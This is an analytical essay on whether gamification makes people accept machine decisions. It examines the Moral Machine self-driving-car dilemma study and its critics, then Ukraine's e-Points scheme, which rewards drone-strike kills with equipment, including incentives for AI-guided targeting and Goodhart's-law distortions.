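A visitor sees two pictures of the same road, each showing a different outcome. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the car can either stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). Skulls mark the people who will die. The only question is "What should the self-driving car do?", and the visitor answers by clicking on a picture. After a short animation, the next crash appears.

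A session consists of 13 crashes. Twelve of them test six preferences, with two crashes for each: humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, one sex over the other, and people of higher social status over those of lower status. The remaining crash has a random mix of characters. The program also varies whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and which group dies if the car stays on course. One group always dies and the other always survives uninjured.

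At the end, a results page shows the characters the visitor spared and sacrificed most often. It also shows how much each of the nine factors mattered in their choices, compared with the average for other visitors. Visitors can share this summary on social media.

Awad and colleagues describe the site as a "serious game" and, in their supplementary material, as a "gamified survey". But it has no points, levels or winners. The closest thing to a score is a comparison with other visitors, which appears only after the 13th choice. The site therefore uses game framing more than gamification. If it changes what people think of machine decisions, the cause is more likely to be the playful setting, the repetition or the wording of the question than any reward.

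### What visitors chose

By the time of the 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues had collected 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, or about 17 decisions per person. In *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, a later interview with Awad about the site's first six years, the interviewer said that more than eight million people had played.

The researchers report each preference as the difference between two probabilities. For age, the probability that visitors spared the younger group was 0.49 higher than the probability that they spared the older group. Because one group always survives, the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the difference can be converted into a share of choices:

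share sparing the young = (1 + 0.49) ÷ 2 ≈ 75%

The table does the same for all nine preferences, using the differences listed in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024). The shares are approximate because the researchers weighted some of the choices.

| Preference | Difference in probability | Approximate share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
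| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Even the strongest preferences are far from unanimous, partly because the scenarios vary several factors at once. Someone who usually spares children may let a child die if saving the child means killing three adults.

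The smaller differences are hard to interpret, because visitors had to choose even when they had no preference. For instance, a difference of 0.12 in favour of women could mean that 56% of people would always have a car spare women and 44% would always have it spare men. It could also mean that 12% would always spare women, while the other 88% have no preference and click at random.

Countries differed mostly in how strong their visitors' preferences were. Visitors from an "Eastern" group of countries, including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, favoured the young much less than others did. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured people of high status more strongly. In nearly all countries, visitors spared women more often than men.

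The visitors were not typical of their countries. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population in age, sex, income and education, and the results barely changed, except for the preference for sparing pedestrians. This correction makes the results more credible as an account of whom people would spare, but it assumes that a young woman who visited the site resembles one who did not. That assumption is much weaker for attitudes to driverless cars, since many visitors may have come because the technology interested them.

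### Why the makers chose a game

The researchers chose an entertaining website mainly because of the number of possible crashes. Combining the nine factors with the site's 20 characters gives about 26 million distinct scenarios, even without the random ones. An ordinary survey could test only a few of them, and the researchers also wanted to compare countries. A website that people enjoyed and shared with friends could provide a large enough sample.

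Awad and Dsouza therefore modelled the site on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. It reached the front page of Reddit twice, and popular video streamers filmed themselves playing. Designing for popularity limited the data they could collect. Awad said in the interview that they would have liked to know as much as possible about their participants, but had to keep questions and text to a minimum.

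The makers also wanted to involve the public. Awad argued that people who make these choices themselves recognise how difficult they are, and that engaging people "will increase trust". He cited no measurements of trust before and after play. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page on the Moral Machine also links this kind of research to psychological obstacles that could undermine trust in driverless cars. Awad's prediction resembles the claim that game-like interfaces make people more comfortable with letting machines decide. However, he expected people to become more comfortable because they would see how hard the decisions are, whereas the claim about games usually depends on the decisions feeling less serious.

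Some visitors clearly found the choices difficult. According to Awad and Dsouza, streamers became more anguished with each crash, because each one upset the rules they had worked out for earlier crashes. Other people rejected the whole situation, and one asked, "can anyone tell me why the car can't just stop". Streamers have an audience to entertain, so their anguish may be partly a performance, but it does not suggest that 13 imaginary crashes made the subject feel trivial.

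Awad and colleagues compared choices made at each of the 13 positions in the sequence and found very similar preferences throughout. Visitors were not noticeably more careless about numbers or age at the 13th crash than at the first. They may have become more used to a machine deciding, but their choices about whom it should spare cannot show whether they did.

### The question visitors never answered

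The question on every screen is how the car should choose. Visitors cannot answer that a car should not make such a choice, or that driverless cars should not be on the road at all. They can refuse only by leaving, and someone who leaves in protest looks the same in the data as someone who leaves for an unrelated reason. To answer, visitors have to accept, at least for the moment, that the machine will decide.

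Visitors can accept that premise without approving of it. An opponent of the death penalty can say that one method of execution is less cruel than another, and nobody would count that answer as support for executions. Similarly, a visitor might think that a driverless car should spare a child and also that governments should ban driverless cars.

The premise has a practical justification, because a driverless car that has lost its brakes will hit someone whether or not anybody has planned for it. Staying on course is also an outcome, so the makers can reasonably ask people which outcome is better. But the answer applies only after somebody has decided to put the car on the road.

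Awad and colleagues knew that people could still refuse the technology through the ethical opt-out, but they expected machines to start making life-or-death decisions in everyday traffic "any time now". They called for a global conversation before that happened, in which people would tell companies and regulators how they wanted the machines to choose.

The wording itself may increase acceptance. Someone who answers 13 questions about how a car should choose may start to take for granted that it should choose. A paper questionnaire with the same wording could have the same effect, so the effect would support the claim about games only if people accepted the premise more readily when playing. The makers' analysis did not test either possibility.

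Awad and colleagues included four questions about attitudes to machine intelligence in an optional survey, but did not use the answers in their paper. The survey always came after the 13 crashes, because they worried that visitors would get tired or bored. The answers could therefore show only what volunteers thought after playing.

### Jaques, Harris and Etienne

Several philosophers have criticised the site for different reasons. Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, objects to its method of asking visitors to judge one crash at a time, as if deciding what a single driver should do. Jaques argues that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy", because a rule in a car's software applies to every crash.

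If every car swerved away from children even when it would hit an elderly person instead, children could run around safely in a supermarket car park while old people risked their lives to buy groceries. The same rule may seem right in a single crash. A rule that protects only law-abiding pedestrians would, in effect, make jaywalking punishable by death. People who think about the whole system can also consider solutions that the two pictures leave out, such as guardrails and better crossings.

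Turning the site's results into a rule would make this problem worse. Visitors spared the younger group in about three-quarters of their choices, but a car that followed the majority whenever age was the only difference would sacrifice the older group every time.

Jaques also argues that the site encourages prejudice. If the only visible difference between two people is that one is a doctor and the other is homeless, a visitor who must choose will probably use that difference. Jaques mentions public acceptance only briefly, agreeing with engineers who complain that talk of rare crashes may frighten people and slow the adoption of safer cars, and does not claim that the site makes people accept machine decisions. Jaques does not oppose games, and ends the essay by hoping for an equally enjoyable one about the wider effects of such rules.

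The philosopher John Harris, whose 2020 critique Paulo and colleagues discuss, objects mainly to using votes to settle moral and legal questions. He argues that public morality develops slowly through history, art, argument and experience, and that a majority can be wrong. He also thinks the website's makers ignore the law. An English court once convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy to stay alive. Harris denies that carmakers may decide in advance to sacrifice innocent people who have not consented.

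One of his complaints is that visitors give their preferences "instantly and thoughtlessly, as if playing a computer game". This concerns the quality of their moral judgements, not their willingness to let a car make the decision. If he is right, visitors have given poor answers about whom a car should spare, but they may still be just as opposed to letting it decide as they were before.

Paulo and colleagues defend collecting such preferences. They point out that laws can change and that public opinion can legitimately influence the change. They also distinguish an emergency at sea from a rule that regulators have years to consider. As for uninformed visitors, they cite research that has found no evidence that philosophers' intuitions about moral cases are more reliable than other people's. These replies show that public preferences may be worth knowing, but not that a quick click captures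 a considered preference.

Of the three critics, Hubert Etienne most directly rejects the assumption behind the site. He opposes letting machines make ethical decisions at all, which makes his criticism the closest to the resistance that Bigman and Gray measured. According to Rigley's summary in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (2022), Etienne argues that a car is not a moral agent, so the chain of responsibility breaks down when it makes an ethical decision. He would leave such decisions to human drivers.

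But this is an argument about what people should accept, not evidence of what they do accept. A practical objection is that if driverless cars crash much less often, leaving the decisions to human drivers would lead to more deaths. Etienne replies that driverless cars would kill different people than human drivers do, so they would not strictly save more people. Rigley finds this part of the paper less convincing, and it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks fewer deaths are better whoever the victims are.

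Etienne also objects to voting, arguing that adding up uninformed beliefs does not produce reasoned knowledge. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) reports a related objection, that the website's makers rely on social acceptability instead of fairness or rightness. Etienne disputes whether public acceptance can make a rule right, an objection he could make even if every visitor approved of driverless cars.

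### Offering equal treatment

The psychologists Bigman and Gray tested one effect of the two-picture format in three online studies, published in *Nature* in 2020 as *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They examined what happens when people can also choose to treat both groups equally. Paulo and colleagues report that the first study asked 2,352 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom how driverless cars should be programmed. Some could choose only between two groups, as on the Moral Machine, while others also had the equality option.

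The equality option was the only one that did not mention killing, so participants could have thought that it saved everybody. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded the option in a second study with 843 Americans.

| Choice | Two options | Equality offered | Equality offered, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the young | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| Save the old | 3.9% | 0.5% | – |
| Treat young and old equally | – | 77.3% | 61.1% |
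| Save more lives | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |
| Treat the larger and smaller groups equally | – | 39.7% | 17.9% |

With the better wording, a clear majority still wanted the car to treat young and old equally, and the preference for saving more lives mostly remained. If the two studies' participants were similar, roughly six in ten of the 96.1% who would save the young when given only two options would choose equality if they could.

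The makers replied in *Nature* with data from the site. Visitors who took the optional survey could correct the results page by moving a slider for each preference, for example between sparing the young and sparing the old. The middle meant that neither mattered more. Of the 585,531 people who could do this, more than 99% moved at least one slider. The strong preferences for sparing humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding remained strong. People tended to move the sliders for weak preferences, such as sparing women, to the middle.

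This is good evidence that the weak preferences resulted in large part from the forced choice. It is less convincing as a defence of the preference for the young. Each slider started where the visitor's own choices had put it, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may not have wanted to contradict themselves. For someone who had spared children all session, moving the slider to the middle would mean admitting that those choices were arbitrary. Bigman and Gray's participants could choose equality from the start. The two groups also differed in other ways, since the slider users were volunteers who had just finished the game.

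It is also unclear what people meant by equality. They may have wanted the car to ignore age and follow a fixed rule, such as staying in its lane, or to choose at random. The difference matters most when the groups are unequal in size. A car that chose at random between one person and five would kill the five half the time, and few of the 17.9% who chose equality in that comparison may have realised this. Paulo and colleagues recommend further research that explains the option more clearly.

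People who select the equality option are still letting the car decide who dies, using a program that ignores age. Paulo and colleagues suggest that some people might prefer not to make this kind of decision and to leave it to others, such as experts. A fuller test would also let people answer that no car should be in a position to choose. The popularity of the equality option shows that people take an option they prefer when it is offered, but it doesn't show how many would say that no car should choose.

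In Bigman and Gray's earlier driving experiment, participants found it much less acceptable for a program than for a human driver to make life-and-death decisions on the road. In the 2020 studies, different participants readily said how such a program should work. The two results are compatible if people can have clear views about how a machine should choose without wanting it to make the choice.

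### Whether crash dilemmas frighten people

Furey and Hill (2020) argue in *MIT’s moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that the site has created "unnecessary public resistance" to driverless cars, the opposite of what the game claim predicts. They say more people will die if the site delays the cars' adoption.

Critics of the Moral Machine website argue that it draws attention to extremely rare crashes, although human error causes most accidents and driverless cars could prevent many of them. They also think its scenarios make morality seem to consist of saving as many lives as possible, which leads people to believe they must choose between a moral car and one that protects their family.

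Furey and Hill use other dilemmas to argue that this is a false choice. Most people think you may refuse to divert a runaway trolley from five strangers towards your own four children. Most think it wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people. In another example, a driverless car must hit one of two vehicles, and only one has a passenger wearing a seat belt. Hitting the vehicle with the belted passenger would give everyone a better chance of surviving, but punish that passenger for being careful. Furey and Hill conclude that people can buy a car that is both moral and acceptable to them, because ordinary morality already allows for family ties and discourages recklessness.

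Their account of the site is too narrow, because the scenarios do vary whether pedestrians are obeying the signal. Visitors spared the law-abiding pedestrians in about 68% of choices, so the site can bring out the same concern about recklessness as the seat-belt example. It leaves out family relationships, although Awad and colleagues say their previous work found that these had no strong effect on moral preferences.

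The dates also weaken the claim that the project is largely responsible for the conflict between moral cars and cars people will buy. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published their evidence of that conflict on the day the site opened, so the site could not have influenced their participants. It may have spread the idea afterwards. Furey and Hill point out that attention to the ethics of driverless cars rose sharply in 2016 and that the site was the top Google result on the subject, but they have no data on whether visitors became more afraid.

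Bonnefon and colleagues list the risk that such studies "unduly scare the public" among the ethical problems of their own field. Members of the Moral Machine team have tested for this by comparing the attitudes of people who had and hadn't come across crash dilemmas before, and by measuring the effect of showing people a dilemma for the first time. Neither test found statistical evidence that the dilemmas worsened attitudes to driverless cars.

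The second test is better evidence because people who already know about these dilemmas may differ from others in many ways. It is evidence against a large, immediate increase in fear, but it could have missed a small one. A single dilemma is also different from a full session on the site followed by months of alarming headlines. The researchers measured attitudes, so the result doesn't show whether anyone became less willing to ride in a driverless taxi.

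The results don't support the claim that game-like interfaces make people more accepting either. Failing to find more fear doesn't show that acceptance grew, and the tests did not compare a playful version of a dilemma with a plain one. Even if Furey and Hill were right, their explanation would have little to do with games, since a newspaper article about the same crashes could frighten people in the same way.

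### Informing debate or setting rules

The makers defend the site mainly by saying that they wanted to start a discussion, not to program cars. Awad and Dsouza write that they were "neither prescribing the use of Moral Machine data" in real vehicles nor trying to replace moral philosophy. The 2018 paper warns policymakers against treating the results as conclusive evidence of what society wants.

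In the interview, Awad described a limited role for public opinion. If experts cannot agree which of two defensible rules to adopt, public preferences could break the tie. Awad said policymakers should ignore some preferences, such as one for saving people of high status. They might also refuse to give children priority, but would then need to explain that decision in a way the public could accept.

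A German government ethics commission had already ruled out using personal features such as age to decide whom a car should save, which conflicts with one of the site's strongest results. Awad and colleagues say officials should expect a backlash if a driverless car ever kills a child under such a rule, but they do not say that the commission must give way. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the philosopher Patrick Lin values the experiment for exposing such disagreements. According to the article, most respondents might agree with the experts if they had time to reflect.

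Some of the makers have gone further than this defence suggests. LaCroix points out that Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan also helped propose a voting-based system for ethical decisions. The system learns from the choices of 1.3 million visitors to the site, predicts what society would prefer in a new dilemma and selects that option. Furey and Hill quote its designers as saying it can "arguably" make "credible decisions" about dilemmas involving driverless cars.

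LaCroix places this proposal a month after the *Nature* paper, while Furey and Hill cite a version from 2017. Either way, some of the team were exploring how machines could use the data around the same time that others were stressing it was only for discussion. Building such a system for research differs from installing it in cars, and Awad said in the interview that the team had no plan to program cars with the data. Still, Harris's and Etienne's criticisms of voting apply directly to that system, even if they are less fair to the website.

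The defence doesn't address the criticism that visitors never say whether a machine should choose who dies. A public debate about driverless cars would normally include people who don't want them, but on the site those people can contribute only by helping to choose the victims.

### What the clicks show about acceptance

A very large number of people spent a few minutes deciding how a machine should choose, which is some evidence of interest in driverless cars, or at least in moral puzzles. The data cannot show what share of the public is willing to do this, because nobody counted the people who saw a link to the site and ignored it. People who find the idea of a machine making such choices repugnant may have been especially likely to ignore the link.

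The data also can't show whether playing changed anyone's mind. Visitors did not report their views before the first crash scenario, and there was no comparison group of people who wanted to play but did something else. If visitors were unusually comfortable with driverless cars, self-selection could explain it, as it could for passengers of driverless taxis.

The makers could have measured the effect with a small change to the site. They could have shown the four questions about machine intelligence to half the visitors before the crashes and to the other half afterwards, choosing the halves at random. A difference between the two groups would then be an effect of the session. Almost 493,000 people completed the survey's questions about their background. With half of them in each group, the smallest effect that the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting is:

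d = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 246,000) ≈ 0.008

This is a tiny fraction of the d of 1.60 that Bigman and Gray found between the human driver and the program. Visitors who left when they saw a questionnaire or quit during the crashes would be a problem, because the two groups might then differ. Asking only one question and counting how many people left each group would reduce this problem. The result would still apply only to people who chose to visit, and a plain version of the same dilemmas would be needed to separate the effect of the game from the effect of its subject.

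National polls cannot show whether playing the game changed people's views on driverless cars. The largest group from any one country in the 2018 paper had 448,125 people. If all of them were American adults, they would make up less than 0.2% of that population. Even if every one of them had switched from opposing driverless cars to favouring them, national support would have risen by less than a fifth of a percentage point, far too little for a poll to detect. The site's publicity reached many more people, but most of them read about the crashes without playing.

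## Points for drone strikes in Ukraine

Unlike the Moral Machine website, where the people who die are drawings, Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus, also called e-Points, awards military units points for killing or wounding real soldiers and destroying their equipment. The units spend the points on more weapons. Most of the points reward decisions that soldiers made themselves, not decisions to let a machine choose whom to kill, so the program is limited evidence that games make people readier to let machines decide who dies.

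### From a filmed hit to a new drone

A unit claiming points for a drone strike needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report. When a crew flies an explosive drone into a Russian position, for example, the drone's camera films the approach but cuts out on impact, so a surveillance drone films the result. The unit uploads the videos to DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to share what their drones and scouts see.

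Analysts in an office block in Kyiv then check the footage. One of them told the BBC that they classify each target as "hit" or "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points (*Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, July 2025). The points go to the unit rather than the pilot.

A leaderboard ranks the units. Petrov reports in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* that units earned 914,101 points in May 2026. A special operations centre of Ukraine's security service came first with 101,074, about 11% of the total. Brave1, the government agency that runs the scheme, studies the best units to find methods that others could copy.

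Units spend their points on Brave1 Market, a government website that officials compare to Amazon. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine launches combat e-points system*, a unit logs in through DELTA and chooses its equipment, and the state's procurement agency processes the order. Until the system changed in 2025, units converted their points into cash and bought equipment themselves. By November 2026 the market listed 1,800 items, and those in stock arrived in about eight days, according to Mukhina's *What do front-line units pick most…* (2026).

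The scheme has grown quickly. In April 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported that more than 181,000 pieces of equipment had been delivered through e-Points since the start of the year, in addition to the ordinary state supply (*Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied*, 2026). Nearly 95% of units operating drones had joined.

Earlier participation figures are harder to reconcile. In The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025), officials said 400 drone units were taking part, up from 95 in August. Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, had told the BBC in July that 90–95% of fighting units were taking part. Perhaps he was counting whole brigades, or units that had signed up but not yet claimed anything.

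### What a strike is worth

Ukraine's cabinet sets the point values, and officials change them as the war changes. The full list is classified, but officials have disclosed many values. The table combines the BBC's figures from July 2025 with those in the Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026), by Ronald Alcala, a US Army colonel who teaches law at West Point. The figure for evacuation comes from ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026).

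| Result | July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier killed | 6 (previously 2) | 12 |
| Enemy soldier wounded | – | 8 |
| Drone operator killed | – | 25 |
| Drone operator wounded | – | 15 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 40 |
| Tank damaged | 20 | 20 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | up to 70 |
| Enemy soldier captured with a drone's help | ten times a kill | 120 |
| Wounded comrade evacuated by ground robot | – | 70 to 120 |

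*Drone units competition awards e-points for the most kills* (2025), an August column in The Philadelphia Inquirer by a writer who visited a drone battalion, gives the value of a tank as eight points. The other reports, from both before and after the column, give 40.

Alcala also reports that a basic explosive drone takes 1.3 points to buy and a Vampire, a larger and more sophisticated drone, takes 43. A kill earns 12 points, so a unit that buys basic drones to attack infantry earns back the points it spent if about 11% of the drones (1.3 ÷ 12) kill a soldier. A unit with a better record ends up with more drones than it started with, which Fedorov called a "self-reinforcing cycle". A unit in a quiet sector, or one whose work is hard to film, earns less equipment however well it does its job.

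Officials believe the point values affect what soldiers do. "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," Fedorov told the BBC. Drone teams killed or wounded more Russian soldiers after officials doubled the reward for infantry in autumn 2025. The Guardian reported 18,000 for September 2025, and the ministry counted more than 35,300 killed or seriously wounded in March 2026. The October 2026 total exceeded 41,000, according to Ukrinform's *У жовтні Сили оборони ліквідували майже 24 тисячі російських загарбників* (2026).

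The points may have contributed, but these totals don't show how much. More units were submitting videos, and they had more drones. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, told the Washington Post that Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and begun relying on small groups of infantry. Crews would then have found more soldiers and fewer tanks to attack regardless of the points, and officials raised the reward because of this shift. The Guardian credits the doubled reward with part of the increase up to September, but the ministry's account from April 2026 dates the doubling to "six months ago", which would be around October.

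### Rewards for using AI

A crew that picks out a soldier, steers the drone into him and collects 12 points has not let a machine decide whether to kill, though the points might make the crew keener to kill or less troubled by it. The scheme would support the claim that games lower resistance to machine judgement only if it rewarded soldiers for using that judgement and the reward changed how they felt about it.

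The evidence for such a reward begins with one sentence in a Guardian report of 3 November 2025. The Guardian wrote that Fedorov had revealed the military was also "incentivising" the use of drones partly controlled by AI. The AI recommends targets and controls the last moments of the flight. The sentence gives no rate, and the incentive could be extra points per hit, a lower price on the market or something else.

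Later announcements suggest that points may reward autonomy, but do not confirm it. In spring 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Updated e-Points system* introduced a points multiplier for "innovative use of unmanned systems". AI guidance might qualify, but the ministry did not mention it. On 5 December 2026, Ukrinform's *Військові отримуватимуть бали за ураження й знищення реактивних «Шахедів»* (2026) reported that shooting down a jet-powered attack drone would now earn five times as many points as shooting down a slower propeller-driven one. The ministry expects this to encourage units to use new tools, including autonomous gun turrets. This is the clearest official link between points and autonomy so far, but the turrets target other machines, and units using piloted interceptors can earn the reward too.

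Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that the number of successful strikes using AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. The announcement does not mention points. Extra points for AI guidance may not have been needed, because the ordinary scheme already favours whatever hits most often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four of a pilot's ten drones each kill a soldier, and that AI guidance raises this to six. The ten drones would then earn 72 points instead of 48. A commander could switch to AI guidance for the points alone and still dislike the idea of a machine choosing targets.

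The two functions the Guardian describes also give the machine different amounts of authority. When the AI recommends a target, a soldier can reject it. When the AI steers the final approach, it carries out a decision a soldier has already made. The ministry says that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". By that account, neither kind of drone is an autonomous weapon.

In the ministry's own test, drones from seven companies each had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six companies passed. There was only one vehicle on the test range, so finding a target amounted to choosing it. On a road with both a troop carrier and an ambulance, finding a target would be different from choosing one, and much would depend on whether the pilot had marked the vehicle beforehand and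 could still call off the attack.

Scoring could plausibly also make crews trust an AI's target recommendations too much, though nobody has reported testing this on Ukrainian crews. Holbrook's participants changed their minds in most disagreements with a robot whose advice was random, even though they had no points to gain. A crew that loses points by hesitating has a reason to check the AI's suggestions even less carefully.

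Every verified strike also adds labelled footage to DELTA, which the ministry says helps train AI models. Soldiers who upload videos to earn a new drone are therefore helping to teach machines to find targets, whether or not they approve of this.

### When the score becomes the reason

An officer with one drone and two possible targets must consider, among other things, which target threatens Ukrainian soldiers, whether a strike would stop an assault, and whether another unit is already dealing with it. Points combine these considerations into one number, which saves time. If officials have set the values well, the target worth more points will usually be the one the officer would have chosen anyway. Points become a problem when the officer looks only at them and stops considering the reasons behind them.

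*Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026) applies Goodhart's law to the scheme. The law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people treat it as a target. Points may track military usefulness as long as crews ignore them, but once crews pursue points, they will look for strikes that score highly, including those that do little for the war.

The table allows a worked example. A crew has one drone left. In a field stands a Russian tank that another unit has already immobilised and whose crew has fled. Nearby, a Russian soldier is crawling towards a Ukrainian trench. The tank cannot move, so the crew has an 80% chance of destroying it, compared with a 50% chance of killing the soldier (both percentages are invented):

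abandoned tank: 0.8 × 40 = 32 points

soldier near the trench: 0.5 × 12 = 6 points

The tank is worth 40 points, more than five times as many as the soldier, though only the soldier is about to hurt anyone. The tank's higher score would sometimes be justified, since the Russians might tow it away tonight and repair it. But whether they can depends on the tank's condition and location, and the score is the same either way.

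Soldiers have complained of this sort of behaviour. One who gave his name as Dymytro told the BBC that units deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled, and spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. In August 2025, Fedorov praised the scheme on Threads as "the magic of modern digital gamification". dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard* collects the replies. A user who presented himself as a soldier compared the units to boys who all chase the ball and never pass. He wrote that when scouts found a target, every unit sent its drones there, and some had collided and exploded. Another user reported often hearing from soldiers that units now shared less information.

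Commanders interviewed by the Guardian disagree. Yuriy Fedorenko, who leads the Achilles regiment, one of the highest-scoring, said his crews sometimes receive orders to hit low-scoring targets and must carry them out. Andriy Poltoratskyi, another commander, said the competition stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive. Both commanders have an interest in presenting their units as disciplined. The people who complained on Threads chose to reply, so they may be unusually dissatisfied. The complaints and the commanders' accounts could both be accurate, because a commander can enforce priorities more easily during an assault than in a quiet period.

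Officials can also correct the point values. The soldier who complained about football pointed out that scouts received no points, although the strikes depended on them. By November, reconnaissance units were earning points for marking targets on a map. Such corrections only partly solve the problem described by Goodhart's law, because each new value also becomes a target. Al-Majdalani argues that Ukraine should debate any change to the points as a strategic decision, because the values influence which units get scarce equipment and which tactics spread.

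### Points for saving lives

The highest values in the table are for keeping people alive. A unit earns ten times as much for capturing a Russian soldier as for killing one, and evacuating a wounded comrade with a ground robot is worth about six to ten kills. Consider a crew that is certain it could kill a soldier but might be able to make him surrender. If p is the chance that he gives himself up, and a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to capture him brings more points when:

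p × 120 > 12, so p > 0.10

A crew that cared only about its score should therefore attempt a capture whenever it had more than a one-in-ten chance of succeeding. Ukraine rewards captures because it needs prisoners to exchange for its own, but a captured soldier survives whatever the motive. The one-in-ten threshold leaves out the time a capture takes and the danger to the crew, which may explain why crews don't always attempt captures despite the large reward.

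A high value for one act does not make that act the main source of points. In October 2026, officials verified a record 598 evacuations by ground robot, along with nearly 24,000 Russian soldiers killed and about 17,000 wounded. If the January values still applied, and every soldier counted as ordinary infantry, the totals would be:

evacuations: 598 × 70 to 120 ≈ 42,000 to 72,000 points

killed and wounded: 24,000 × 12 + 17,000 × 8 ≈ 424,000 points

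Units would have earned roughly six to ten times as much from killing and wounding as from evacuation. Evacuations also depend on how many comrades are hurt within reach of a robot, so a unit cannot simply decide to do more of them.

### Play or procurement

Many commentators think the scheme makes killing feel like play. *How warfare has been ‘gamified’ in Ukraine* (Mills, 2026) describes it as a programme in which "points win prizes", a phrase from television game shows. The comparison is easy to make because some pilots use video game controllers and teams with names such as Phoenix compete for places on a leaderboard. Alcala quotes a Ukrainian prosecutor who wants soldiers to come home as human beings, not killing machines.

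Officials and some soldiers describe the points scheme as a way to buy equipment. Small drone crews use up their drones quickly, and the ordinary procurement system is slow. On the market, a unit can choose what it needs and leave a review for other units to read. Volodymyr, a soldier in a territorial defence brigade, told the BBC that the scheme is "a way to make up for what we lose". Al-Majdalani sees it as combining data collection, equipment buying and recognition, which armies usually keep separate, and doesn't think efficiency alone describes what the scheme does.

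The scheme is plainly gamification, but the evidence that soldiers experience it as play is weaker. Poltoratskyi called the competition healthy rather than fun. Fedorov said that he and his colleagues had become "pretty much emotionless" about putting a price on human lives, and that it felt like "just technical work". His account suggests that routine can stop people feeling the weight of a decision, which is what critics fear games will do.

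Soldiers also disagree about whether the points motivate anyone. "Jack", from a mechanised brigade, told the BBC that little else motivates his exhausted comrades. "Snake" replied that points won't stop people from deserting. Both may be talking mostly about the equipment that points buy, rather than the competition. A soldier whose unit has run out of drones would want more even if the unit ordered them on a paper form and there was no ranking. To test whether the ranking matters, the ministry could hide the leaderboard from a random half of the units while letting all of them keep earning and spending points. If those units behaved the same as the rest, the competition would matter little.

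### Whether points can reward lawful conduct

Two US Army lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the scheme can encourage soldiers to obey the law, including the principle of distinction, which requires them to attack military targets and not civilians. A unit gets points only if it submits video, so someone outside the unit can see what it attacked. If officials award points only for lawful strikes, a unit that wants better drones has a selfish reason to follow the rules. The recordings could also serve later as evidence of war crimes.

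The main weakness, which Bird and Lukomski identify themselves, is that a unit may be free to withhold footage of a strike it would rather not explain. A strike on a civilian earns nothing, so the unit has no reason to upload it, and the archive would mostly contain strikes that units were proud of. Bird and Lukomski also concede that a crew chasing points might attack on incomplete information, though they expect the shortage of munitions to discourage waste. That is doubtful, because a successful strike earns enough to replace the drone several times over.

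Alcala considers whether the scheme amounts to outlawry, an old and poorly defined offence of placing an enemy outside the law's protection and inviting people to kill him. The British military manual extends the ban on outlawry to rewards for killing or wounding "all enemies, or of a class of enemy persons". Read literally, that wording seems to cover a scheme that awards 12 points for a soldier and 25 for a drone operator. The manual permits rewards for capturing enemies unharmed.

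Alcala nevertheless concludes that Ukraine does not appear to be breaking the law. Outlawry doesn't appear in the main treaties, and enemy soldiers are lawful targets in any case. The scheme rewards attacks that the law already allows and doesn't require anyone to ignore a surrender or kill the wounded. He still urges caution, because a reward might affect how soldiers interpret an ambiguous situation.

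A unit earns 8 points for wounding a soldier and 12 for killing him, so a second strike on a wounded man might raise its reward. That caution is needed here because soldiers are not allowed to attack an enemy who is too badly hurt to defend himself. A surrender can also be hard to recognise from the air. The Washington Post describes a video in which a Russian soldier sees the drone, throws his hands above his head and begins to run. The next video shows his body. The crew had only moments to judge whether he was surrendering or only panicking.

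### The "PlayStation mentality"

The worry that screens make killing too easy predates Ukraine's points system. In 2010, Philip Alston, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that drone crews thousands of miles from the battlefield risked developing a "Playstation" mentality to killing. He was thinking mainly of American operators, who worked without points or prizes, and he worried that distance and the screen could cause a form of moral disengagement.

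The geographer Derek Gregory argued in *From a View to a Kill* (2011) that the problem for US Air Force drone crews over Afghanistan might be closeness rather than detachment, because the video feeds gave them a strong sense of being near the American troops they were protecting. A crew that feels this way takes its work very seriously but may also be too quick to see a threat.

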